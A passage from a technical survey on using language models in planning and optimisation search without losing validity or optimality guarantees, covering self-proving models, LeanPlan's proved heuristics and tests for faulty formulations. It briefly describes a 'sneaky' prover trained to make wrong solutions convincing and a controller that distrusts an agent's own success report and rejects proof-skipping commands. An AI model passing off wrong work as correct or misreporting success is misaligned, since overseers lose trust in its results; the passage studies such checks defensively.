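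The same release settled how fast the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices must grow. In October, OpenAI had shown that about n^(9/4) operations are enough for two n × n matrices. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that the November proof of a matching lower bound was an even bigger shock than learning the answer. He had not expected any lower bound of this kind to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. The October method already had the best possible growth rate, but nobody could have known that before the November proof.

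An unreleased internal model produced the manuscripts in OpenAI's October release, according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). OpenAI warns there that some results without Lean proofs "could have issues". Readers still have to work through the arguments for those results or wait for someone else to do so.

### Models trained to prove their own answers

Some researchers train models to supply a proof with every answer. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum define a self-proving model as one that usually gives a correct answer and proves to a fixed verification program that the answer is correct. The verifier must be sound for every input, meaning that no model has more than a small probability of getting it to accept a wrong answer.

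One test of the idea used the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which is the largest whole number that divides both. The greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53. A proof can consist of two multipliers, 1 and −1, because 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, so no common divisor is larger than 53. The verifier only has to confirm this equation and check that 53 divides both numbers.

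One way to train the model is to give it examples of proofs that the verifier accepted. Another is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when the verifier accepts its proof. Neither guarantees that the model will succeed on a given problem. But when the verifier rejects a proof, the user knows not to rely on that answer, which they couldn't know from the model's track record alone.

Self-proving models can also use interactive proofs, in which the verifier asks random questions. If a false claim passes each round with a probability of at most ½, it passes 20 rounds less than once in a million attempts. Shamir proved around 1990 that every question in PSPACE has an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier, including questions about optimal plans that are too long to write out. Interactive proofs avoid the limit on short certificates, but the prover may need an enormous amount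 of computation. A record of the conversation isn't a certificate for third parties, because they can't be sure that the questions were random.

Later work replaces the fixed verifier with a trained one. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), researchers at OpenAI trained a model to write solutions to school maths problems that a smaller model could check. They also trained the smaller model against a "sneaky" prover, which tried to make wrong solutions convincing. This approach can cover problems that have no formal checker. But there is no proof that the smaller model is sound, so its past accuracy is again the only reason to trust its approval.

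### What must still be trusted

Users of a certificate still have to trust the checker. VeriPB expands the proof into a more detailed form, and a second checker, CakePB, then checks every step. According to Koops and colleagues, CakePB is the formally verified program, although Dold and colleagues describe VeriPB that way. A machine-checked proof shows that CakePB, down to its machine code, accepts only correct conclusions. *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB* (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2026) presents the two as a single system.

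The formal problem also has to match the intended one. While working on *The Refutation Gap*, the researcher built the matrices for one cipher with the wrong structure. A proof about the wrong matrix would have passed every check. The error was noticed only because the program needed 134 gates for a matrix whose published count, by the same method, was 121.

Language models increasingly write such formal descriptions themselves. *RPX* (2026) presents certificates for cases where an AI agent rewrites an optimisation problem in a different form. These certificates prove how the two formal versions are related, but not that either version matches the user's plain-language request.

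## Using a language model in a search without losing the guarantee

A search program can use a language model to write whole plans that the program then tests, list the next states at each step, write the code or PDDL files that define the problem, or write the heuristic that guides the search. Whether the optimality guarantee survives depends on how the model's mistakes affect the search. Some mistakes only slow it down, while others make it skip a better plan without anyone noticing.

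### Whole plans tested by a verifier

*Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed a design called LLM-Modulo, in which a language model generates a plan and external critics test it. One critic might check preconditions and another a deadline. Any problems the critics find go into the next prompt, and the loop ends when a plan passes every critic's test. Stechly and colleagues tested a loop of this kind by combining GPT-4 with VAL.

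If the critics are sound, every plan that passes them is valid. The loop is not complete, because the model may never propose a plan that works. Katz and colleagues point out that the loop may also run forever, and that limiting the number of rounds makes it stop but doesn't make it complete.

The loop doesn't guarantee optimality either. If the model first proposes the eight-action jug plan, VAL accepts it and the loop ends. A critic that rejected every plan longer than necessary would restore the guarantee, but it would have to solve the coNP-complete problem described earlier. It would probably do so by running an optimal planner, and the user could just use that planner's plan. A critic can much more easily enforce a fixed limit, such as "at most ten actions", because it only has to count the actions.

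### Successors listed by the model

Tree of Thoughts runs a search algorithm but uses the model to list the possible next states. Reasoning via Planning (RAP) does the same with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples paths and explores the promising ones more. Katz and colleagues explain that in both methods the model may list a next state that no action can reach, so the search isn't sound. The model may also omit a state that an action can reach.

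*Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) describes getting successors from a model either by sampling it several times or by asking it once for a list of b different proposals. An external validator can then discard impossible successors, which makes the search sound again, but it doesn't add any the model omitted. If the model leaves out (2, 3) as a successor of (5, 0) in the jug puzzle, breadth-first search returns the eight-action plan, just as it does when a programmer forgets that action.

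The paper compares this design to partial expansion, which also generates only some of a state's successors at first. Partial-expansion algorithms can keep the optimality guarantee because they generate the rest later. A program that relies on a model's proposals has no record of which successors are missing.

Even a very low error rate matters when a search generates many successors. In one experiment by Katz and colleagues, breadth-first search generated 129,408 successors while solving 502 Blocksworld tasks with only four or five blocks each. A model that left out one successor in 10,000 would have missed about 13. Katz and colleagues estimate that calling GPT-4 throughout this search would have taken about 14 days and cost over $1,000.

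*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested the breadth-first version of Tree of Thoughts with GPT-4 on 140 planning tasks. The search found five valid plans, two of them optimal. Most runs reached the 200-second limit, and GPT-4 often failed to recognise whether a plan had reached the goal. A current model would do much better, but a user still could not tell from the result whether a successor was missing.

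### Code for the successor function and goal test

Katz and colleagues proposed a different approach, Thought of Search, in which the model writes the successor function and the goal test as code, once for each type of problem. An ordinary search program then uses this code without calling the model again.

In the Game of 24, for example, a state is a list of numbers. An action replaces two of them with their sum, difference, product or quotient, so [6, 6, 6, 6] can lead to [6, 6, 12], then [6, 18], then [24]. A game has at most 4,573 states. GPT-4 needed 1.2 attempts on average to write the successor function and one to write the goal test, with a person checking the code. Katz and colleagues repeated this five times and ran breadth-first search with each version on 1,362 games. Every version solved 1,361 games and reported that the other had no solution. The whole set took between 1.92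 and 6.83 seconds, about as long as a single call to GPT-4.

The search is sound and complete only if the code is correct, and the example code in the paper contains a bug. Its goal test checks whether the last number equals exactly 24, but standard computer arithmetic rounds fractions. The hand 3, 3, 8, 8 has the solution 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), but the program would compute this as 23.99999999999999 and report the hand as unsolvable. If the hand is among the 1,362 games, it is the one Katz and colleagues describe as having no solution. Using exact fractions would fix the bug.

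Every solution to the Game of 24 takes three steps, so the game doesn't test whether the search finds shortest solutions, but Blocksworld does. GPT-4 needed an average of 2.8 attempts to write a correct successor function for Blocksworld. A common mistake was to copy a state incompletely, so that changing the copy also changed the original. With a correct function, breadth-first search solved all 502 tasks in 0.56 to 9.7 seconds, depending on the version.

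Katz and colleagues write that breadth-first search guarantees an optimal plan while language models "can never provide such a guarantee", because checking that a plan is optimal is as hard as finding an optimal one. But checking is also that hard for search programs, so this doesn't explain why breadth-first search can give the guarantee and language models can't.

#### Replacing the human reviewer with tests

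Thought of Search needs a programmer to review the code. In 2026, Cao, Katz and colleagues, in *Automating Thought of Search*, replaced the reviewer with automatic tests. When a test fails, the model receives the failing example and revises its code, with up to ten calls per function. The tests cover three things:

- The goal test must give the right answer on known examples. In the Game of 24, [24] is a goal and [24, 1] is not.
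- The successor function must not produce obviously impossible states. A trial search checks each successor against a simple rule, such as that every step in the Game of 24 leaves one number fewer. It also checks that the function finishes within a second and doesn't alter the original state.
- The successor function must list successors that the tester already knows. For [6, 4], these include [24], [2] and [−2].

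Cao and colleagues treat the last test as optional because a search can return valid plans even if some successors are missing. But the test is essential if the plans must be optimal.

They tried five models on five types of problem. With all the tests, GPT-4o's average accuracy over five runs was 100% on four types and 93% on the fifth, Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes in a maze. In Blocksworld and Sokoban, they counted only optimal solutions. Before any feedback, GPT-4o had averaged 40% on small crosswords and 76% on Sokoban.

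Cao and colleagues acknowledge that passing the tests doesn't prove the code is correct. In one Sokoban run without the rule about impossible states, the code from Llama 3.1 70B let boxes move onto squares occupied by other boxes. It passed every unit test but solved none of the evaluation tasks. Checking that the player and boxes were all on different squares would have exposed the bug.

### PDDL files for an existing planner

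A model can instead describe the problem in PDDL and leave the search to an existing planner. In LLM+P, the method of Liu and colleagues, a person supplies the domain file, which defines the actions. Given one worked example, GPT-4 writes the task file from an English description. A planner solves the task, and GPT-4 translates the plan into English.

In a demonstration, a home robot had to put a bottle in the pantry and throw away a soup can that was on the way. The planner's plan had the robot carry the bottle to the can, put the bottle down, throw away the can and pick the bottle up again, at a total cost of 22. GPT-4's own plan had the robot go to the pantry first and come back for the can, at a cost of 31.

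Given a worked example, GPT-4 alone wrote 24 valid plans for the same 140 tasks, and 13 of them were optimal. LLM+P found 64 plans using a planner that guarantees optimality. For tasks where that planner ran out of time, Liu and colleagues also report results from LAMA, a satisficing planner, which doesn't guarantee optimality. Including these plans raises the total to 97. Liu and colleagues write in the abstract that LLM+P provides optimal solutions "for most problems", but 64 out of 140 is 46%. A system that switches to a satisficing planner after a time-out needs to tell the user about the switch, because the user can't see from the plan which kind of planner produced it.

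LLM+P solved none of the tasks without the worked example. When the example was included, most failures came from errors in the task file. For instance, GPT-4 omitted connections between floor tiles, which made the task unsolvable. The user notices a failure like this, but an error that leaves the task solvable is more dangerous because the planner then returns an optimal plan for the wrong task.

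In newer systems, the model also writes the domain file. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language-model agents write both files and repair them using error messages from VAL and the planner. On four sets of planning problems, GPT-5.4 scored 7% to 49% on its own and 90% to 100% with this system. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without it. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each plan matched a reference answer, so the scores don't show whether the plans were optimal. That depends on which planner the system uses and whether both files are right.

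### Heuristics written by a model

Larger tasks have too many states for breadth-first search, so the search needs a heuristic. Experts used to write the best heuristics for particular domains by hand. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had language models write such heuristics as Python programs and kept those that did best on training tasks. With greedy best-first search, which always expands the state with the lowest estimate, the best of these heuristics solved more new tasks than strong general-purpose ones. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) used models to develop heuristics that work in any domain.

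A bad heuristic can't make such a search return an invalid plan, because the heuristic only affects the order in which the program examines states. The PDDL files still determine the actions and the goal. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) also prevented a bad heuristic from making the search miss a solution. If the model's code gives a state an infinite estimate, meaning that the goal is unreachable from it, their program substitutes a large number. The search then leaves that state until late but never discards it, so it remains complete when there are finitely many states. Chen and colleagues didn't use A\*, because the model's heuristics might not be admissible.

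A test may not reveal that a heuristic is inadmissible, because A\* can still return an optimal plan. Suppose a model suggests estimating the remaining cost in the jug puzzle as h = |4 − x|, where x is the number of litres in the large jug. With unit costs, this overestimates at (0, 2), where h is 4 but two actions are enough to reach the goal. A\* still returns the optimal six-action plan.

Now suppose we want to use as little water as possible. After some steps, the open list contains these two states, and every other state on it has a higher value:

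| State | Water used so far | Estimate | Total | Water needed to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | 10 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| (1, 3) | 9 | 3 | 12 | 0 |

A\* selects (5, 2), reaches (4, 3) and returns the six-action plan, which uses 10 litres. The eight-action plan, which goes through (1, 3), uses 9. One pour from (1, 3) would have reached the goal without using any more water, but the heuristic estimated that reaching the goal from there would take another 3 litres.

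### Heuristics with a proof of admissibility

*LeanPlan* requires the model to prove that its heuristic is admissible. The process runs once for each domain:

1. An ordinary program translates the domain file into Lean.
2. A coding agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, receives the translation, a set of training tasks and a library of existing proofs. It writes a heuristic and a proof.
3. The agent also writes checks for any assumptions the proof needs, such as that no block in Blocksworld has two others directly on top of it.
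4. The agent runs the planner on the training tasks and keeps revising its work until it judges that it can't improve the heuristic further.
5. A separate program, the controller, decides whether to accept the result.

The proof must cover every task in the domain, of any size, that satisfies the assumptions. It must show that the two conditions described earlier hold for every state the search can reach: the estimate is zero at every goal, and no action lowers the estimate by more than the action's cost.

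The proof is about the code that the planner runs, so the heuristic in use cannot differ from the proved one.

The controller ignores the agent's report of success. It rejects files that add new axioms or use Lean commands that skip a proof or trust unverified code. It then rebuilds everything, has Lean check the proofs again and confirms that the assumptions hold for every training task. A heuristic that always returns zero would pass all these checks, so the controller also tests whether the heuristic is useful. LeanPlan must solve at least as many training tasks with the heuristic as Scorpion does, and expand fewer states in total on the tasks that both solve.

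The agent took 70 minutes per domain on average, tried about ten versions of the heuristic and cost $17.30. It succeeded in all thirteen domains.

Before each new task, LeanPlan checks the assumptions and does not use the heuristic if any of them fails. These checks exposed an error in a training task from the 2023 planning competition. The file listed a floor tile as clear even though a robot stood on it, so a second robot could have moved onto the same tile. The organisers have since corrected the error.

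#### The lift heuristic

In the Miconic domain, a lift takes passengers to their floors. One action moves the lift to any other floor, lets one passenger board or lets one passenger leave. The agent's heuristic is

h = 2W + R + F

where W is the number of passengers still waiting and R the number in the lift. F is the number of different floors the lift still has to visit to pick up or deliver these passengers, not counting the floor where it is now. A waiting passenger needs two actions, to board and to leave, and a passenger in the lift needs one.

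Suppose the lift is at floor 1, Ann wants to go from floor 2 to floor 3, and Ben wants to go from floor 3 to floor 2.

| Action | Waiting | In the lift | Floors needed | 2W + R + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Ann, Ben | – | 2, 3 | 4 + 0 + 2 = 6 |
| Move to floor 2 | Ann, Ben | – | 3 | 4 + 0 + 1 = 5 |
| Ann boards | Ben | Ann | 3 | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 |
| Move to floor 3 | Ben | Ann | 2 | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 |
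| Ann leaves | Ben | – | 2 | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 |
| Ben boards | – | Ben | 2 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Move to floor 2 | – | Ben | – | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Ben leaves | – | – | – | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |

The plan takes seven actions, and the estimate at the start is six. The estimate is allowed to be too low, and here it is one too low because the lift has to visit floor 2 twice and the formula counts only one visit.

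No action lowers the estimate by more than 1. A move reaches only one floor, so it lowers F by at most 1. When a waiting passenger boards, 2(W + 1) + R becomes 2W + (R + 1), which is exactly 1 less. Boarding doesn't reduce F, because F already excludes the current floor. When a passenger leaves, R falls by 1 and F again stays the same. The estimate is zero when no one is left to serve, so both conditions hold.

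A small mistake in the heuristic would make a Lean proof impossible, even if the heuristic had worked well on every training task. Suppose the agent counted each floor once per passenger, and both Ann and Ben wanted to go from floor 2 to floor 3. The estimate at the start would be 4 + 4 = 8, although six actions are enough. Moving to floor 2 would then break the second condition, because this one action would lower the estimate by 2, from 8 to 6.

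#### Results and limits

*LeanPlan* compares the planner with Scorpion on 90 test tasks from each of 13 domains, with five minutes per task. Ten domains come from the 2023 competition. The other three were unpublished before the experiments, so GPT-5.6 Sol could not have seen them in public training data.

| Domain | Scorpion | LeanPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 11 | 20 |
| Childsnack | 9 | 16 |
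| Ferry | 19 | 29 |
| Floortile | 20 | 20 |
| Miconic | 40 | 37 |
| Rovers | 17 | 18 |
| Satellite | 27 | 25 |
| Sokoban | 31 | 30 |
| Spanner | 30 | 72 |
| Transport | 17 | 14 |
| Competition domains, total | 221 | 281 |
| Orrery | 18 | 20 |
| Cisterns | 26 | 25 |
| Qubit Routing | 7 | 22 |
| New domains, total | 51 | 67 |

Much of the lead comes from Spanner and Qubit Routing. Without them, LeanPlan solved 254 tasks and Scorpion 235, and Scorpion did better in five of the thirteen domains. In Spanner, a worker walks along a one-way path, picking up spanners to tighten nuts at the far end. Each spanner can tighten only one nut. LeanPlan's heuristic compares the number of loose nuts with the number of spanners the worker has or can still reach. If five nuts are loose and only four spanners are available, it discards the state. Without such a test, a search can waste a lot of time on states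 where the worker has already walked past a needed spanner.

The heuristics also worked on tasks much larger than the agent's training tasks. Of the 595 competition tasks with more objects than any training task in their domain, LeanPlan solved 53 and Scorpion solved 13.

The comparison doesn't count the time the agent spent developing each heuristic. Scorpion needs no training tasks and can start on a new domain immediately, so LeanPlan's approach best suits someone who expects many tasks from the same domain. The experiments used one model and one run per domain, so they don't show how much the results would vary.

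LeanPlan handles only a basic part of PDDL in which every action costs 1. Its assumptions can also exclude legitimate tasks. It rejected three of the 90 Cisterns tasks, one of which Scorpion solved.

LeanPlan represents infinity by 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion, and discards any state with an estimate that high. The proof shows only that no plan from such a state costs less than 2⁴⁰, so it doesn't certify that the state is a dead end or that a task has no plan.

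The user also has to trust the parts that the proofs don't cover: Lean's proof checker, its compiler and runtime system, the program that reads the PDDL files, and the Lean definitions of what PDDL means. Proof logging, by contrast, produces a certificate for each plan, which the user can check without trusting the planner.

### Abstractions chosen by a model

In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, Phung, Drexler and colleagues avoid needing a new proof in each domain. Their model writes a program that chooses patterns, the sets of facts to keep in the pattern databases described earlier. The search uses these databases for its estimates, which are never too high, whichever facts the program chooses. A poor choice of patterns therefore makes the search slower but can't make the plan suboptimal.

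The planner combines several patterns by adding their estimates. To avoid counting the same action twice, it divides the action's cost among the patterns. If two patterns both involve a lift movement of cost 1, each might count ½ of that cost, so the sum of the estimates is still at most the real cost.

Phung and colleagues used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 to improve these programs over 100 rounds in each of seven domains, then tested the best program on 30 tasks per domain. It solved 61 of the 210 tasks. Two standard methods of choosing patterns, which use no language model, solved 75 and 74. The difference came from Miconic, where the model's patterns solved 4 tasks and the standard methods solved 20 and 19. Across the other six domains, the model's patterns solved 57 tasks and each standard method solved 55.

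The model's choices helped. When Phung and colleagues kept the goal facts and the size of each pattern but chose the other facts at random, the planner solved only 41 tasks. The model's patterns usually gave weaker guidance than the best standard ones, but the planner could look up their estimates faster.

LeanPlan lets the model use any argument it can prove, such as the comparison of nuts and spanners, while Phung and colleagues only let it choose patterns. Their method has no proof that can fail and doesn't depend on special assumptions about the tasks, but it relies on the planner, in this case Scorpion, to build the databases and divide the costs correctly.

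### Choosing a design

The table lists what each design guarantees if the problem description is right and the planner or verifier has no bugs.

| What the model supplies | Guarantee | Effect of a mistake by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plans, tested by a verifier | Valid plans | More attempts, no plan, or a plan that is too long |
| Successors at each step | None, or valid plans if a validator checks each step | A missed solution or a plan that is too long |
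| Code for the successor function and goal test | Optimal plans, if the code is correct | Possibly a plan that is too long or invalid |
| PDDL files for an optimal planner | Optimal plans for the task in the files | Possibly an optimal plan for the wrong task |
| An unproved heuristic | Valid plans | A slower search or, with A\*, a plan that costs too much |
| A heuristic with a checked proof | Optimal plans | Lean rejects the proof, or the search is slow |
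| Patterns | Optimal plans | A slower search |

If any valid plan will do, a model with a verifier is the simplest choice. It can handle tasks far too large for an optimal planner, as Gemini 3 Pro did in Blocksworld. A satisficing planner with a model-written heuristic is another good option, particularly for many similar tasks.

The easiest way to get an optimal plan for a small problem that nobody has described formally is to have a language model write the successor function and goal test, then run breadth-first search. Most programmers can read a few dozen lines of Python and test them on cases they know. PDDL takes more expertise, but it lets the user switch planners and check plans with VAL. If a correct PDDL description already exists and the task is a one-off, the user can run an optimal planner without a language model.

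A proved heuristic or a pattern program is worth the effort when many tasks from one domain need optimal plans and standard planners are too slow. LeanPlan has stronger results against standard methods, although the two studies used different test tasks and time limits. So far, only the pattern method can handle tasks with unequal action costs.

There is little reason to ask a model for successors at every step when the rules are clear enough to write as code. Tree of Thoughts remains useful for problems whose rules are too unclear to code. In the crossword experiments, for example, Katz and colleagues gave their search a list of ten possible answers to each clue, while Tree of Thoughts had the model generate the answers. This makes Tree of Thoughts more flexible, but the model may never generate the correct answer.

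A model's plan can also help an optimal search without weakening the guarantee. Suppose VAL accepts a plan of 24 actions from a model. A search with an admissible heuristic can then discard every state whose cost so far plus estimate is 24 or more, because no plan through that state can be shorter. If the search runs out of states without finding a shorter plan, the model's plan is optimal. With a poor plan, the search discards fewer states and takes more time or memory, but the result is still correct.

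## Deciding how far to rely on an answer in practice

Every guarantee so far applies to the problem as formally described. If that description leaves out something the user needs, a correct solver returns a plan that is proved optimal for the wrong problem.

### One missing deadline

A van has to leave a depot, deliver to customers A, B and C in some order, and return as soon as possible. These are the driving times in minutes:

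| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 10 | 25 | 20 |
| A | – | 20 | 25 |
| B | 20 | – | 15 |

Customer B closes 25 minutes after the van leaves. Suppose a language model leaves only this deadline out of its formulation. The six possible orders take 65, 75 or 90 minutes, and the solver correctly proves that 65 is the minimum, for the route A, B, C. But that route reaches B after 30 minutes, which is too late, and the same loop in reverse reaches B after 35. The van has to visit B first to arrive on time, and the fastest route that does so is B, C, A, at 75 minutes.

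As with a successor function that lists impossible moves, the omission does no harm if the solver's answer meets the missing requirement anyway. For example, if B closed after 30 minutes, the route A, B, C would be on time and still optimal. A user can therefore tell whether the omission mattered by checking the answer against a separate list of requirements.

An unnecessary constraint or a missing action is harder to notice, because the answer still meets every real requirement but may take more steps than necessary.

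### How often formulations are wrong

The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) lists missing or incorrect constraints as the most common error in formulations written by models. Variables of the wrong type, such as ones that allow fractions of a truck, are second, followed by misread numbers and then the wrong objective.

In *ReLoop*, Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared how often code written by language models runs with how often it gives the right answer. They wrote 190 problems about managing a retailer's stock, in which shelf lives, storage limits and delivery delays interact. DeepSeek-V3.2's programs returned a feasible solution for 91.1% of the problems, but "feasible" only means that the solution satisfied the constraints in the program. They returned the correct optimal value for one problem (0.5%). Claude Opus 4.6's programs returned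 a feasible solution for 72.1% of the problems and the correct optimal value for 22.6%.

The DeepSeek result is an extreme case. On two other benchmarks, the same model's programs gave the correct value for 60.1% and 50.0% of the problems. The retail problems also share rules that models often misread. For example, the reference solution charges no storage cost for stock that expires at the end of the current period, but models often charge it. One such misreading could make nearly all 190 answers wrong. Benchmarks can also contain errors. According to Peran and colleagues, up to 54% of the reference answers in IndustryOR, the benchmark on which DeepSeek scored 50.0%, may be flawed.

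A correct optimal value does not prove that the formulation is correct. *Peering Inside the Black Box* (Refai and Ahmed, 2025) describes a problem of assigning aircraft to routes, where the model's formulation included only two of the four constraints, those on availability and demand. It omitted the capacity constraint and the rule that each decision is yes or no, and it added a constraint that wasn't in the reference. The optimality gap was still zero because the errors did not change the optimal value with those numbers, but the same formulation could fail with others.

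A faulty formulation of an optimization problem often has the same optimal value as the correct one. In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, Li and Hai (2026) inserted one error at a time into 326 correct formulations, and the optimal value stayed the same in 1,321 of the 5,545 faulty versions (23.8%).

### Asking for speed as well as correctness

A user whose solver is slow might ask the model for a faster formulation. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Formalize, Don't Optimize* on CP-SynC-XL, a benchmark of 100 combinatorial problems with 4,577 instances. Three models wrote search algorithms in plain Python, Python formulations for the solver library OR-Tools, and formulations for the same solver in MiniZinc, a language designed for such problems. One prompt asked only for a correct program, and the other also asked for efficiency. Each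 program had 256 seconds per instance.

| Model | Method | Instances solved correctly: basic prompt → speed prompt | Returned answers that were correct: basic prompt → speed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Plain Python | 63.4% → 63.0% | 81.2% → 80.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Python with solver | 70.2% → 71.1% | 89.3% → 88.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | MiniZinc | 52.2% → 54.1% | 92.4% → 90.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plain Python | 60.6% → 64.0% | 85.6% → 84.1% |
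| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Python with solver | 71.6% → 72.2% | 87.8% → 88.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | MiniZinc | 54.4% → 50.8% | 92.5% → 89.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Plain Python | 29.1% → 29.5% | 60.9% → 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Python with solver | 43.9% → 36.5% | 83.9% → 67.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | MiniZinc | 30.0% → 26.9% | 88.8% → 83.3% |

The request for speed produced a median speed-up of only 1.03 to 1.12 times, and many instances became slower. The two stronger models lost little accuracy overall, although their results on some problems fell sharply. DeepSeek lost much more, especially with the Python solver.

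Some of the errors came from shortcuts that nobody had proved safe. The model might replace a complete search with an approximate one, or add a bound that excludes the best solution. In the jug puzzle, for example, a rule against emptying the small jug would exclude the six-action plan, and an exact solver would then return the eight-action plan as optimal.

Even with the basic prompt, about one in ten answers that the two stronger models got from the solver was wrong. Wang and colleagues examined 750 wrong answers from the Python solver programs, taken from the twelve problems with the most such errors. All 750 came from mistranslating the problem. The model had dropped one or two stated constraints in 38% of cases and misunderstood the required output format in 36%. In another 16% it had substituted a more familiar problem, for example by treating a shopper's choice of markets as a tour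 through all of them. In the other 10% it had misread special values in the data, such as zeros.

### Checking a formulation

Someone who knows the problem can write down the requirements without looking at the formulation, then check the answer against the list. In the delivery example, the line "B by minute 25" is enough to expose the error.

Small cases with known answers can test the formulation. If the only customer is 25 minutes away and closes after 20, a correct formulation has no solution, while one that ignores deadlines returns a 50-minute round trip. *VeriSimpl* uses the solver to generate simplified cases for this kind of check. We can also test the formulation with a route that breaks a rule. If it accepts the route A, B, C, which breaks a deadline, the formulation has left that deadline out. Li and Hai mention VRPCoder, a vehicle routing system that tests both valid routes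 and routes that break exactly one rule.

#### Changing the numbers

Changing a number and solving again can also reveal errors. Lian and colleagues cut a capacity to a thousandth of its value, or multiply demand by 100. If the optimal value moves by less than 5%, they treat the constraint as probably missing and ask the model to repair the program. On one benchmark, this raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 75.4% to 79.8% correct. On the retail problems, it did not change the share of correct answers. A different prompt, which had the model work in stages from understanding the problem to checking the code, raised that share from 22.6% to 31.1%.

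The direction of a change can also reveal an error. In a case from *OptiLoop* (2026), the formulation did not charge the intended production cost for the goods supplied. The code looked reasonable, but the cost moved in the wrong direction when the order grew. A repair based on this test brought the gap to 0%, while reviewing the code alone left a gap of 89.9%.

A correct formulation can fail a test with a fixed threshold. For example, reducing a limit may change nothing if a stricter one already applies. Such a test flagged 54.9% of Li and Hai's 326 correct formulations. They therefore designed tests based on theorems. For instance, a larger budget can never make the best plan worse, and removing all the requirements from a problem that has only costs must bring the total to zero. These tests flagged none of the correct formulations and caught 56.1% of the errors of five main kinds.

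The tests were weakest at catching omitted constraints. They caught 42.9% of them when given a separate, complete list of constraints, and none without it. If a deadline is missing from the formulation, the program has no deadline to vary.

Li and Hai also compared several checkers on 132 faulty formulations and 60 correct ones:

| Checker | Faulty formulations flagged | Correct formulations flagged |
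|---|---|---|
| Tests based on theorems | 47.7% | 0% |
| Threshold test | 78.8% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as reviewer | 87.1% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash as reviewer, majority of five verdicts | 93.2% | 11.7% |

The best language-model reviewer caught far more errors than the theorem-based tests, but its warnings don't prove that a formulation is faulty. If 10 of 100 formulations were faulty, then at these rates the reviewer would flag about nine of the faulty ones and about eleven of the correct ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false alarms. It makes sense to act on the theorem-based warnings first and have a person check the others.

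#### Checking from two sides

*Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to check both the formulation and its solution. In one check, a model translates the formulation back into a plain description and compares it with the original problem. In the other, a model puts the numerical solution into words and looks for absurdities, such as more water leaving a reservoir than enters it. With the old model GPT-4o-mini, the full method averaged 64.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 32.7% for a plain prompt. The full method also writes the first formulation differently from a plain prompt, so some of the gain may not come from the checks.

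Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, compare a model's written mathematics with its code. They use a logic solver to look for a decision that one allows and the other forbids. For example, if the mathematics includes B's deadline and the code doesn't, the mathematics forbids the route A, B, C but the code allows it. If the solver proves that no such decision exists, the two allow exactly the same decisions. A similar test compares their objectives.

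The mathematics and code initially matched in 43.2% of outputs from models of six sizes on 3,034 problems. Repairs raised this to 88.2%, but only 40.2% of outputs had both a match and the correct answer. In another 48% of outputs, the mathematics and code matched but the answer was wrong, which can happen when both omit the same requirement.

A user can also ask for several formulations. *Generating Robust Portfolios of Optimization Models using Large Language Models* recommends this because no single formulation is guaranteed to be reliable. As with planners, comparing the results can expose an error, but formulations that agree may still omit the same thing.

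### Uncertain outcomes and competing aims

Some formulations omit nothing but still depend on judgements that no solver can check. Suppose a driver can take a motorway, which takes 50 minutes when clear and 110 when jammed, or a back road, which always takes 65. If the probability of a jam is p, the motorway takes 50 + 60p minutes on average, so it is faster than the back road only when p is below 0.25. The motorway averages 62 minutes at p = 0.2, which makes it optimal, but 68 minutes at p = 0.3, which makes the back road optimal.

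A certificate can prove that 62 is less than 65, but not that the probability of a jam is 0.2. It also assumes that the average is what matters. For a van carrying blood to a hospital that needs it within 70 minutes, the back road is better if there is any chance of a jam.

The formulation may also leave out the option of getting information before acting. If the driver can check the traffic before leaving, the best policy is to take the motorway when it is clear and the back road when it isn't. At p = 0.2 this averages 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 65 = 53 minutes, nine fewer than the better fixed route. The searches described earlier assume that each action has exactly one outcome, so they can prove a plan optimal only among fixed plans, not among plans that respond to events.

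Competing aims raise a similar problem. Suppose schedule X costs $100 and emits 30 kg of carbon dioxide, while schedule Y costs $120 and emits 20 kg. Y is better only if avoiding a kilogram of emissions is worth more than $2. People may disagree about that figure, and a model asked for "the best schedule" may choose a schedule without mentioning it. A solver can still rule out a schedule Z that costs $130 and emits 35 kg, because Z costs more and emits more than either X or Y.

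Asking where the answer changes, such as at p = 0.25 or $2 per kilogram, is therefore more useful than asking for a single optimum. If everyone agrees which side of that point the true value is on, they don't need to agree on the exact value. If plausible values lie on both sides, a longer search won't settle the choice. Uncertainty that affects all options equally matters less. For example, a 5% rise in fuel prices raises the cost of every route but doesn't change which route uses the least fuel.

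Li and Hai's tests don't yet cover uncertain data or multiple objectives, which would need theorems of their own.

### When a good valid plan is enough

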